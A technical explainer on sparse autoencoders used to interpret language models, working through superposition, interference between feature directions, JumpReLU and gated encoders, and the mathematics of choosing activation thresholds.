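# Setting Activation Thresholds in Sparse Autoencoders When Features Interfere

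## Sparse autoencoders, superposition and the two causes of a small activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of the language model produces a list of d numbers, called the layer's activation. Individual numbers in the list are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder approximates the list as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one property a person could name, such as the text being in French.

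For any given input, the autoencoder should leave most of the dictionary's directions out of the sum. It computes one number per direction and includes the direction only if that number exceeds a threshold. A large number is easy to interpret, but a small one may mean either that the property is weakly present or that it is absent and other properties, whose directions partly overlap with this one, have contributed to the number. The autoencoder treats both cases the same way because it compares only the number with the threshold.

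### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property that the model represents. The common assumption, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out at length, is that each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space of activations and a magnitude on each input. With unit directions v_1, …, v_m and magnitudes a_1, …, a_m, the activation is then

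x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_m v_m,

where a magnitude of zero means that the feature is absent, as most features are on most inputs. The assumption is a strong one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, point to quantities that vary along curves and to concepts that span several dimensions, so the formula will not fit everything inside a language model.

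A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than d features as directions, some of them must overlap, meaning that their inner product isn't zero. This overlap is called superposition, though Shi and colleagues use the term only if a single decoder can also recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks. They trained each network to reconstruct synthetic features, which were zero most of the time, after passing them through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. A linear network kept the d most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a nonlinearity at its output kept more than d, and the number grew as the features became rarer, because rare features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this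 behaviour carries over to real networks.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The autoencoder has to learn the directions v_i from a large sample of activations. Its units are called latents, and each is meant to represent one feature. Papers often use "feature" for both, but a latent can fire when its feature is absent, so the two need separate names.

In matrix form the computation is short:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

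f = φ(z)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The pre-activation z_i of latent i is the dot product of the activation x with the latent's encoder direction, row i of W_enc, plus entry i of b_enc. The activation function φ sets most entries to zero, and its output f_i is the latent's estimate of the feature's magnitude. The decoder multiplies each f_i by column i of W_dec, then sums the results and adds a constant b_dec to give x̂, an approximation of x.

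Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the training loss in a form that covers most variants, leaving aside the auxiliary terms that some of them add:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The squared distance measures reconstruction error, while S penalizes activity, with weight λ. With an L0 penalty, S counts the latents that fire, so each firing adds λ to the loss whatever its size. With an L1 penalty, S sums the values f_i, so each firing adds to the loss in proportion to its size. The L1 penalty came first and is easier to train with. It needs a constraint, usually that the decoder's columns have length one, because otherwise training could halve every f_i and double the columns, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

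### A positive reading from an absent feature

Suppose that training has gone perfectly, so that latent i reads along v_i itself, with no bias. Its pre-activation is then

z_i = a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (v_i · v_j).

The sum on the right is the interference. It depends on which other features are active, how strongly, and how their directions overlap with v_i.

Three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise inner products of −1/2. If feature 1 alone is active with magnitude 1, the three projections are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a rule that discards negative numbers recovers the input exactly. Elhage and colleagues observe that negative interference does no harm under such a rule as long as only one feature is active at a time, which fits the geometries their models learned in training. The rule no longer recovers the correct magnitudes when more than one feature is active.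 If features 1 and 2 are both active at magnitude 1, each has a projection of 1/2. If feature 1 is active at 1 and feature 2 at 1/2, feature 2 has a projection of exactly zero and goes undetected. All three at equal strength cancel to the zero vector, which, as Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can distinguish from an empty input. If the features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000.

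In this arrangement, interference can make an active feature look inactive, but it can't make an inactive feature look active. With two more directions, it can do both. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active on 5% of inputs, and the networks arranged the directions as a regular pentagon. If the directions have unit length, neighbours, which are 72 degrees apart, have inner product 0.31, and the other pairs have −0.81. The projections are as follows.

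| What is active | onto v_1 | onto v_2 | onto v_3 | onto v_4 | onto v_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Feature 2 at 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Features 1 and 3 at 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Latent 2 has the value 0.31 both when its feature is weakly present and when its feature is absent and feature 1 is fully on. All five projections together are enough to separate these two inputs, and methods that solve for all the magnitudes jointly use them. The kind of encoder described above applies its nonlinearity to each latent's value separately, so it gives latent 2 the same output for both. In the bottom row, features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the activation that feature 2 would produce alone at 0.62. Latent 2 therefore has the largest value even though its feature is absent, and the activation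 itself doesn't determine which features are present.

The encoder can reduce interference by reading along a direction other than v_i, but it cannot eliminate interference for every latent. That would require the m-by-m matrix of inner products between reading directions and feature directions to be the identity, which has rank m, but vectors in d dimensions give a matrix of rank at most d. Inputs to language models also usually have more than one active feature. For example, the autoencoders that human raters assessed in the JumpReLU study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues had roughly 20, 75 or 150 active latents per token. In such inputs, interference is a sum of many small positive and negative overlaps, and its spread grows with the number of active features.

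### Why ReLU is a poor detector

The early autoencoders used the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The JumpReLU paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues opens with a figure of a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is active and low, but not always negative, when the feature is inactive. ReLU passes every positive value, so it also passes low ones that occur when the feature is inactive. In the pentagon, feature 1 alone activates three latents, and two of them are false positives.

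Lowering the encoder bias removes these activations. With a bias of −0.31, latents 2 and 5 output zero, but latent 1 now outputs 0.69 for a feature whose magnitude is 1. Under ReLU, the bias that sets the threshold for firing also lowers every activation above that threshold by the same amount. This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage. Multiplying the output by 1.45 corrects the value only at magnitude 1. A true magnitude of 0.6 comes out as 0.42, and a true magnitude of 1.5 comes out as 1.72.

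The remedy is to give the cut-off a parameter of its own. JumpReLU with threshold θ > 0 is

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. In the pentagon, when only feature 1 is on, at magnitude 1, a threshold of 0.35 sets latents 2 and 5 to zero and leaves latent 1 at exactly 1.00. Training θ is tricky because, for any single input, a tiny change in θ almost never changes the loss. The threshold also doesn't correct the activations that exceed it. If features 1 and 2 are both on at magnitude 1, their latents each have an activation of 1.31, and JumpReLU leaves the extra 0.31 from interference in place.

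*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much of the same team, works through a noisy version of the argument. When the feature is absent, the projection follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which represents interference. When the feature is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1/2. A ReLU that starts at 0 measures the feature's magnitude well but fires on half of the inputs without the feature. Starting it at 1 cuts that share to about 16% but distorts the magnitudes. Even with the output doubled to compensate, a projection of 1.5 comes out as 1 and a projection of 3 as 4. A JumpReLU with its threshold at 1 returns 1.5 and 3. The paper offers this example as an untested aid to intuition, and it assumes the feature is present half the time, far more often than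 is likely in a real model.

The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, independently of the bias. For an autoencoder with a single latent, a feature of magnitude 1, and an L1 penalty with λ = 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, where f is the latent's activation. This loss is smallest at f = 1/2. For a general magnitude a and penalty λ, the minimum is at a − λ/2. L1 training therefore shrinks the estimates of features that are plainly present, while a false activation of 0.05 adds only 0.05λ to the loss. An L0 penalty adds the full λ for that false activation and does not shrink correct ones.

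### Separating detection from measurement

The gated encoder, which the same paper introduced, splits each latent into two paths:

f = 1[W_gate x + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag x + b_mag)

(The full version first subtracts the decoder's bias from x.) The gate path outputs 1 or 0 to determine whether the latent fires, and the magnitude path sets its value when it does. Training applies the L1 penalty only to the gate path, so it no longer shrinks the activation value.

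Two separate matrices would double the encoder's weights, so both paths share their directions, with each row of W_mag equal to the corresponding row of W_gate times a positive factor ρ. With that restriction, the gated encoder can compute the same functions as a JumpReLU encoder, although the two are trained differently. For one latent, the magnitude reading is z = w_mag · x + b_mag, and the gate opens when w_gate · x + b_gate > 0. Multiplying this condition by ρ and replacing ρ w_gate · x with z − b_mag gives z > θ, where θ = b_mag − ρ b_gate. The latent therefore returns z above the threshold θ and 0 below it, unless θ is negative, in which case it is an ordinary ReLU.

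In practice, separation removes shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage by the factor γ, which is 1 for unbiased reconstructions and below 1 for reconstructions that are too small. On layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Google language model, γ was 0.77 for an ordinary autoencoder with about 10 active latents and 1.00 for a gated one with the same number. However, γ varied erratically across the ordinary autoencoders and was well above 1 for several elsewhere in the model.

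Shrinkage accounted for only the smaller part of the gated autoencoder's advantage in reconstruction. When the team froze an ordinary autoencoder and learned only a new scale and offset for its magnitudes, the shrinkage went away but most of the advantage was still missing. The gated autoencoder had also learned better directions. The team acknowledged that pruning the many weak activations of ordinary autoencoders, which amounts to adding a threshold after training, might close some of the gap. In the later JumpReLU study, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations at least as well as gated ones with the same number of active latents, and human raters judged the latents about equally interpretable. These measurements do not include false positives, because counting them requires knowing when a feature is really present, and nobody knows that for a language model.

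### The two errors

Once θ stands on its own, placing it becomes a detection problem with four outcomes.

| | Latent fires (z > θ) | Latent silent (z ≤ θ) |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature present** | correct detection | missed activation |
| **Feature absent** | false positive | correct silence |

If the encoder's weights are fixed, changing θ does not affect z, so raising θ can only move inputs from the left column to the right. Each move in the bottom row removes a false positive, and each move in the top row creates a missed activation. Recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, can therefore only fall or stay the same. Precision, the share of firings that are correct, usually rises, but it can fall if raising θ removes mostly correct firings.

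In the pentagon, raising the threshold θ reduces false positives but makes a latent miss more occurrences of its own feature. Suppose exactly one feature is active at a time, with a magnitude spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues. At θ = 0, a latent detects every occurrence of its own feature but also fires on every occurrence of either neighbour. At θ = 0.15, it misses 15% of its own feature's occurrences and still fires on about half of each neighbour's. At θ = 0.31, it no longer fires on its neighbours, but it misses 31% of its own feature's occurrences.

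The error from thresholding depends heavily on how often features are weakly present. If no magnitude in the pentagon fell below 0.4, any θ between 0.31 and 0.4 would separate single-feature inputs without error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect, but treat as an open question, that most features are essentially yes-or-no properties and that the magnitude tracks the model's confidence in them. If so, a feature that is present could still have a low magnitude when the model's confidence is low.

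## How large interference is and how it grows with the number of active features

In the pentagon, the largest interference from a single active feature was a workable guide to the threshold. When dozens of features are active in thousands of dimensions, interference almost never reaches its largest possible size, so its typical size is a more useful guide.

### From single overlaps to an interference scale

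The interference on a latent that reads along v_i is the sum of a_j (v_i · v_j) over the other active features. Suppose the directions are independent unit vectors, distributed uniformly over all orientations in d dimensions. Rotation preserves inner products, so we can take v_i to be the first coordinate axis, which makes the overlap v_i · v_j the first coordinate of v_j. The squares of the d coordinates of v_j add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/d. Since each coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, the overlap has mean 0 and variance 1/d. In 1,000 dimensions, its standard deviation is about 0.032.

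With k active features, the interference adds k independent overlaps, each multiplied by a magnitude. Variances of independent terms add, which gives the interference scale:

σ = √(k × mean squared magnitude / d).

Because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, σ grows with the square root of k. Doubling every magnitude doubles σ, so only the ratio of a feature's magnitude to σ matters for detection. The number of features m matters indirectly, although it does not appear in the formula. If each feature is active with probability p, then k = mp, which grows with m. A larger m also means more inactive features, and so more chances for a false positive.

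The later calculations use a running example with d = 1,000 dimensions and m = 10,000 features, each active on 0.4% of inputs (p = 0.004) with magnitude 1. On average k = 40 features are active, and σ = √(40/1,000) = 0.2. Doubling p to 0.008 multiplies σ by √2, or about 1.41.

| p | Active features k | σ | Magnitude 1 in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| 0.002 | 20 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
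| 0.004 | 40 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.008 | 80 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| 0.016 | 160 | 0.40 | 2.5 |

An input has 9,960 absent features. If their readings follow a normal distribution, the largest is usually around 0.76. The smallest reading among the 40 present features is usually around 0.58, so even with a separation of five standard deviations, no single threshold sorts all 10,000 features correctly on a typical input.

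The number of active features, k, also varies. If features switch on independently, k has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6.3, so σ lies between about 0.17 and 0.23 on most inputs.

### The exact law for Gaussian directions

The calculation so far gives a mean and a variance. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the full joint distribution of the readings, under assumptions that make it exact at any size. They draw every coordinate of every direction independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, so each direction has length approximately 1. Features are either 0 or 1, and exactly k of them are active, chosen at random without regard to the directions.

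Let H be the squared length of the activation x divided by k. It has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d), which is 0.045 in the running example. Jointly for all features, the readings then have the distribution

absent feature: √(kH/d) × W

present feature: H + √(kH/d) × (Z − Z̄)

where every W and every Z is an independent standard normal number and Z̄ is the average of the k values of Z. Absent features have readings centred on 0, present features have readings centred near 1, and both groups share one scale, which is √(k/d) apart from the small fluctuation in H.

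The proof holds x fixed. An absent feature's direction was not used to form x, so it is still a random vector independent of x, and its inner product with x is normal with variance kH/d, the squared length of x divided by d. A present feature's direction equals x/k plus a random remainder. The x/k part contributes H to the reading, and the remainder contributes the noise. Z̄ is subtracted because the k present readings must add up to the squared length of x, so if some are above H, others must be below it.

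H moves all the present readings on an input up or down together, by about 0.045. Averaged over H, a present reading has variance (k + 1)/d, slightly more than the k/d of an absent one, because the length of its own direction varies. If all directions have length exactly 1, the absent reading has the larger variance. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that an absent feature receives interference from k others in this case, and a present feature from only k − 1. With k = 40 the two scales are 0.200 and 0.197, so the difference hardly matters.

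Vompa also checked the normal approximation in simulations, counting an input as a failure if any reading was off by more than a chosen tolerance. The simulations covered 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features and 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each combination. The predicted failure rate approached the observed one as failures became rare, down to 0.25% of inputs, the lowest rate the simulations could measure reliably. Because an error in any one of hundreds or thousands of features counts as a failure, this tests the far tail of the distribution for a single feature. The dictionaries were random, though, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the approximation holds for learned ones.

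The same paper gives a guarantee that does not rely on the normal approximation. With 40 of 10,000 features active, about 4,100 dimensions are enough to keep every interference term below 0.5 on 95% of inputs. The normal approximation gives about 3,300. Both figures are well above the 1,000 dimensions in the running example.

The most important assumption is that the active set is independent of the directions. Someone who has seen the dictionary could activate the features that overlap most with one direction, and the interference would then grow in proportion to k instead of √k. In the running example, the 40 directions best aligned with v_i have an average overlap of about 0.09 with it. Activating them together produces a reading of about 3.7 for feature i when it is absent, more than 18 times σ. Li and colleagues show that a network meant to detect pairs of features correctly on every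 input needs a width of order k² log m, compared with k log m for typical inputs.

A layer may also carry activity that the dictionary does not describe. In an extension of the law, Li and colleagues add independent Gaussian content to x and find that it has the same effect as additional active features. If it has the variance of K − k features, σ becomes √(K/d). In the running example, if the dictionary covers only a quarter of the active directions, σ is 0.4, although the dictionary still describes 40 active features. This is a reason to expect more interference in a sparse autoencoder trained on a real model than the count of active latents suggests.

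### When the bell curve is a poor approximation

Li and colleagues' law describes all the readings on one input, whereas a threshold applies to one latent across all inputs. Once the dictionary is trained, that latent's overlaps with other features are fixed. The latent's interference follows a bell curve across inputs only if many features of comparable size contribute to it.

When few features are active, interference often has heavier tails than a normal distribution. If p is lowered to 0.0001 in the running example, one feature is active on average and σ is 0.032. On 37% of inputs no feature is active and the interference is exactly zero. Yet it exceeds 3σ on about 0.75% of inputs, compared with 0.13% for a normal distribution, because interference has a larger spread on the occasional input with three or four active features. This is a problem for a feature that is often present at 0.1,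 but not for one of magnitude 1, since 3σ is less than 0.1.

A few very large magnitudes do more damage, and σ averaged over inputs can hide them. If we add to the running example a feature with magnitude 10 that is active on 1% of inputs, the average variance rises only from 0.040 to 0.041, but on that 1% of inputs the scale across latents is 0.37 instead of 0.20. The errors also fall on the same latents every time. About 230 of the 10,000 directions overlap with the large feature by 0.063 or more, and each of those latents receives an extra 0.63 or more whenever the feature is active. This case is realistic, since Vompa describes the magnitudes in language models as strongly decaying, meaning that a few features on each input are much stronger than the rest.

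Unequal overlaps have a similar effect. Suppose a feature has ten close neighbours, each overlapping it by 0.3. They raise its σ only from 0.20 to 0.21, but in about 4% of inputs one of them is active and shifts the reading by 0.3. This raises the share of inputs on which the absent feature reads above 0.7 from about 2 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000.

### Features that occur together

The remaining assumption is that features activate independently. Real features often occur together. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than others to mention Christmas. If such features also have overlapping directions, the interference on a latent tends to be positive exactly when its feature is present, so it can no longer be treated as noise.

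Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied interference using features they could observe directly. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each passage of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress that record (to 1,000 numbers in one version) and restore it. The network models superposition, with one direction per word, but is not a sparse autoencoder. Its output for a word is a ReLU applied to the sum of the word's own signal, the interference from other words in the passage, and a bias.

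Interference can also help the network reconstruct a word. In 81% of the held-out passages that contained "Beatles", the rest of the passage improved the word's reconstruction. The network explained almost none of the variance of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames when they appeared alone, but more than half in their normal contexts. Similarly, "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas", although the months' contributions nearly cancel in a passage that lists all twelve.

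In a linear network, if the words' joint statistics need no more dimensions than the network has, the interference on word i equals (1 − ‖w_i‖²) times the word's own value, where w_i is its learned direction. If the squared length of that direction is 0.3, the word supplies 30% of its own reading, and the words that occur with it supply the other 70%. Weight decay, a training penalty on the total squared size of the weights, favors such short directions, and Prieto and colleagues found this arrangement more often in networks trained with it. Real text meets the condition only approximately, so some harmful interference remains. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was good enough for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the nonlinearity.

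Helpful overlap doesn't remove the need for a threshold, because the companions also occur without the feature. For example, a feature could have ten companions that each overlap it by 0.1, in a setting otherwise like the running example. When all ten are on, the feature's reading is about 2 if it is present and about 1 if it is absent, with a spread of about 0.17 from everything else. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between 0 and the feature's own magnitude, would fire wrongly in almost every context where all the companions are on without the feature, while a threshold of 1.5 would rarely err. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, a negative bias before the ReLU serves as this threshold.

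Vompa objects that a reader of the activations may care most about unusual combinations, such as Christmas in July, where the features that usually appear together do not. A latent that depends on those companion features for most of its reading will miss its own feature in such cases. It is unclear how common each mechanism is in large language models, and Prieto and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when each one dominates.

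### What an encoder can remove before thresholding

Subtracting a constant removes the part of the interference that is the same on every input. This part is the average interference, which for latent i is p times the sum of its overlaps when features are independent and have magnitude 1. With random directions that sum is small, and in the running example the average is only about 0.013 from zero. Learned directions may share a common component, which can make the average larger. If the average overlap were 0.01, a third of the typical size of a random overlap, the average interference would be 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, or twice σ.

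The encoder's bias can cancel most of this offset, and so can subtracting b_dec from x beforehand, as the gated autoencoder does. Some remains because the offset varies with k, which differs between inputs. This variation has a standard deviation of 0.063 and increases the total spread from 0.20 to 0.21.

Reading along a direction g_i other than v_i can lower the interference that remains. The encoder has to keep g_i · v_i = 1, so that the feature still registers at its true magnitude. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, work out how far this can go. Averaged over all pairs of features, the squared overlap cannot fall below

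(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

For m much larger than 1, this is close to 1/d times (1 − d/m). In the running example, the best possible encoder therefore lowers σ from 0.20 to 0.19. The reduction is larger in small dictionaries, at about 12% with 4.5 features per dimension compared with 0.6% with 85. In some arrangements, v_i is already the best direction to read along. The pentagon is one example, because its average squared overlap of 0.375 is exactly the bound for five features in two dimensions.

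Interference on an individual latent can be far from the average. The smallest possible total squared overlap for feature i is 1/h_i − 1, where h_i is the feature's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is low if many other features crowd the same part of the space. The leverages always add up to d, so their mean in the running example is 0.1, which corresponds to σ = 0.19. With the best encoder, a crowded feature with leverage 0.05 would still have σ = 0.28, while an isolated one with leverage 0.2 would have σ = 0.13. These differences are a good argument for giving each latent its own threshold.

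Borobia and colleagues computed the leverages for 40 published weight matrices, 24 of them decoders of sparse autoencoders. The average squared overlap under the best encoder was between 1.006 and 1.20 times the bound, whereas random dictionaries of the same shapes came within 0.05% of it. Autoencoders trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised language model stayed within 0.7%, which suggests that the excess comes from what the trained model represents. The largest excess raises σ by only about 10% on average. However, the measurement uses only the decoder and treats all features as equally active.

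When activity is uneven, a separate encoder direction helps much more. The earlier feature with magnitude 10, for example, adds 0.63 to the reading of a latent that overlaps it by 0.063. To eliminate that contribution, we can remove the component of v_i along the large feature's direction and rescale so that the latent still reads 1 for its own feature. The rescaling amplifies all other interference by about 0.2%. This works for a handful of dominant features. If activity is spread evenly over thousands, no better encoder direction exists, and the bound applies.

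### Subtracting the features already found

Going beyond this bound takes more than one pass over the activation. Suppose a first pass in the running example identifies 30 of the 40 active features with their correct magnitudes. Subtracting them from x leaves 10 active features, and the interference scale drops from 0.2 to 0.1. If the first pass also wrongly detects 5 absent features, subtracting them adds 5 spurious contributions to the remainder, and the scale is √(15/1,000) ≈ 0.12. Features that were ambiguous at first can therefore become clear if the early decisions are mostly right.

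Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message-passing algorithms for compressed sensing*, developed a method of this kind called approximate message passing, for the closely related problem of recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. Let V be the matrix with the feature directions as columns, â the current estimate of all magnitudes and r the remainder. Starting from â = 0 and r = x, each round computes

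new â = η(â + Vᵀr)

new r = x − V(new â) + (n/d) × (old r),

where n is the number of nonzero entries in the new â. The function η subtracts a threshold θ from every value above it and sets the rest to zero, which for nonnegative magnitudes makes it a ReLU with a bias of −θ. The first round is therefore the same computation as one pass of a ReLU encoder that reads along the feature directions.

The last term, known from statistical physics as the Onsager reaction term, is the unusual part. The old estimate was computed from the same V, so a plain remainder is correlated with the errors in it. The extra term cancels this correlation, and the errors before each thresholding step again look like fresh normal noise. Their scale follows a recursion that Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in the second part of *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, call state evolution:

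(new σ)² = (m/d) × average of (η(a + σZ) − a)².

Here a is a feature's true magnitude, Z is a standard normal variable, and the average is over all features, present and absent. The noise variance in the next round is the mean squared error from this round multiplied by the number of features per dimension. When â = 0, the error is a itself, so the noise has its starting standard deviation, √(k × mean squared magnitude / d).

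In the running example, with θ set to twice the current σ in each round, the recursion gives σ values of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, which continue towards zero. The shrinkage caused by the ReLU also vanishes, because θ falls with σ. If θ is the best multiple of σ, the noise still dies out with up to about 240 active features. Above that, it settles at a positive level and some errors are permanent. A single pass with 240 active features would have σ = 0.49.

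These figures depend on strong assumptions. *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) proves that the recursion is correct for matrices with independent Gaussian entries, in the limit of large dimensions. The method also takes V as given, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary, and the learned directions are not independent or evenly spread.

Most sparse autoencoders make one pass, because it is fast and easy to train, so their thresholds have to handle the full interference. Vompa proposes an encoder that repeats the subtraction a few times with learned step sizes and keeps only the largest estimates after each round. Its advantage over simpler schemes depends on how steeply the magnitudes decay. In language models, where they decay steeply, it worked better to find the strongest feature, subtract it and search the remainder for the next one.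 The methods were closer together for image models, whose magnitudes are more even.

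## Where a threshold makes the fewest detection errors

If we know how large the interference on a feature's direction usually is and how often the feature occurs, we can work out which threshold θ gives the fewest errors.

### A feature of known magnitude

Suppose that the feature is present with probability p, always at magnitude 1, and that the interference is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in either case. With Z a standard normal variable, the latent's expected number of errors per input is

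(1 − p) × P(σZ > θ) + p × P(1 + σZ ≤ θ).

The first term counts false positives and the second counts missed activations. The sum is smallest where a small further increase would remove exactly as many false positives as it adds misses, which happens at the reading that absent and present features produce equally often:

(1 − p) exp(−θ²/2σ²) = p exp(−(θ − 1)²/2σ²).

After taking logarithms, the θ² terms cancel and leave

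θ = 1/2 + σ² ln((1 − p)/p).

The second term adjusts the threshold for how rare the feature is. A reading of exactly 1/2 is equally far from 0 and 1, so it leaves the probability that the feature is present at p, which is 0.4% in the running example (d = 1,000, m = 10,000, p = 0.004, σ = 0.2). Absent cases outnumber present ones by 249 to 1, so the reading must be higher than 1/2 before presence is more likely than absence. Each extra 0.1 in the reading multiplies the odds of presence by about 12. The chance that the feature is present is therefore 5% at a reading of 0.6, 37% at 0.7 and 88% at 0.8. It passes one half at θ = 0.5 + 0.04 × 5.52 = 0.72.

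The rarity term makes a large difference to the error counts. With θ at the midpoint, 0.5, each absent feature has a 0.6% chance of firing. Because there are 9,960 absent features, this produces about 62 false positives per input, against 40 features that are really present, so most firings are wrong. The midpoint misses only about 0.25 features per input. Raising θ to 0.72 reduces false positives to about 1.6 per input and increases misses to about 3.3. Precision rises from 39% to 96%, and recall falls from 99% to 92%.

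These counts are for inputs with exactly 40 active features. If features switch on independently, the number varies, and inputs with more than 40 add more false positives than inputs with fewer than 40 remove. The average at θ = 0.72 is then about 2.2 false positives, and the number of misses is almost unchanged.

### Why density raises the best threshold

If every feature occurs twice as often, p = 0.008 and 80 features are active on average. The logarithm falls from 5.52 to 4.82, which alone would lower the best threshold to 0.69. But the interference comes from those same features, so σ² doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 and the best threshold rises to 0.89. That threshold still gives many more errors than before, about 9 false positives and 27 misses out of 80. Keeping the old threshold of 0.72 would give 54 false positives and 13 misses.

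The same thing happens at any realistic density. With σ² = mp/d, the rarity term is

(m/d) × p × ln((1 − p)/p),

which increases with p until p is about 0.22. The factor p grows faster than the logarithm shrinks.

| p | Active features | σ | Best θ | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.002 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
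| 0.004 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.008 | 80 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 8.6 | 27 |
| 0.016 | 160 | 0.40 | 1.16 | 19 | 105 |

In the bottom row, the best threshold is above the feature's own magnitude, so the latent fires only when interference pushes the reading above the threshold. It misses about two thirds of the feature's occurrences, but still makes slightly fewer errors than a latent that never fires, which would miss all 160 and make no false positives.

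Unlike density, which is a property of the whole dictionary, rarity can differ from one feature to the next. If one feature in the running example occurs on 10% of inputs and the rest stay as they are, σ hardly changes and that feature's best threshold is 0.59. For a feature that occurs on one input in 100,000, the best threshold is 0.96, and the latent misses 42% of the occurrences. Differences in frequency are therefore another reason, besides differences in crowding, to set a separate threshold for each latent.

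The rule is sensitive to errors in σ. Li and colleagues point out that a threshold calibrated only to the features being read is too close to the midpoint if the layer also carries other activity. In the earlier case where the dictionary covers only a quarter of the active directions and σ is 0.4, the best threshold is 1.38, and it still misses 33 of the 40 features. Counting only the 40 known features would give θ = 0.72 and about 360 false positives per input. Measuring σ on real activations is therefore safer than inferring it from the number of active latents.

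The formula also assumes a bell curve. For other distributions, the best threshold is still the reading at which the feature is equally likely to be present or absent, but a heavier tail moves that reading. For the earlier feature with ten close neighbours, the formula gives 0.74 when σ is adjusted for them, while a calculation that includes the occasional shift from an active neighbour gives 0.79.

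### Making no error at all

A stricter aim is to classify all m features correctly on the same input. Then the largest reading among the absent features has to stay below θ and the smallest among the present ones has to stay above it. The largest of n independent standard normal values is close to √(2 ln n) when n is large. Writing

t0 = √(2 ln(m − k)) and t1 = √(2 ln k),

we need roughly

σ t0 < θ < 1 − σ t1.

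Such a θ exists if σ(t0 + t1) is less than 1. Since σ = √(k/d), the layer needs a width of about

d = k(t0 + t1)²,

and at exactly that width the only candidate is θ = t0/(t0 + t1). In a wider layer there is some room, and Li and colleagues put the threshold in the middle of it, at 1/2 + σ(t0 − t1)/2.

This result is the simplest case of their theorem about threshold units that read several features at once. The theorem assumes random Gaussian directions and lets k and m/k grow without limit. The probability that an input has no errors tends to one if d exceeds the stated width by any fixed percentage, and to zero for every common threshold if d falls short by any fixed percentage. The expected number of errors also tends to zero above this width and grows without limit below it.

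In the running example, t0 is 4.29 and t1 is 2.72, which gives d ≈ 1,960 and θ = 0.61. The example has only 1,000 dimensions, so it can't meet this standard. The asymptotic formula is only a rough guide at these sizes. Under the normal model, a layer with 1,960 dimensions and this threshold would classify about 80% of inputs without error.

Both aims give the same θ at that width. The rarity term contains ln((m − k)/k), which equals (t0² − t1²)/2. Inserting this and σ = 1/(t0 + t1) into the error-minimising formula gives t0/(t0 + t1) again. Requiring perfect detection mainly increases the number of dimensions needed. In a narrower layer the two thresholds differ. At 1,000 dimensions, the middle-of-the-gap formula gives 0.66 and the error-minimising formula gives 0.72, but by then the gap has usually closed.

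Average accuracy is a very weak test of detection. In the same layer, with θ = 0.72 and 1,000 dimensions, about 0.05% of decisions are wrong, yet 99% of inputs contain at least one error. Latents that never fired would be wrong on only 0.4% of decisions. Li and colleagues show that the average error rate goes to zero whenever d/k grows without limit, however many features there are.

### The cost of the midpoint

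With θ fixed at 1/2, the required width depends only on the absent features, because there are more of them and so their readings include more extreme values. We need σ t0 < 1/2, or d > 4k t0². In the running example, this is about 2,950 dimensions, about 50% more than with the best threshold. At 1,960 dimensions, the best threshold classifies 80% of inputs without error, compared with 10% for a threshold of 1/2.

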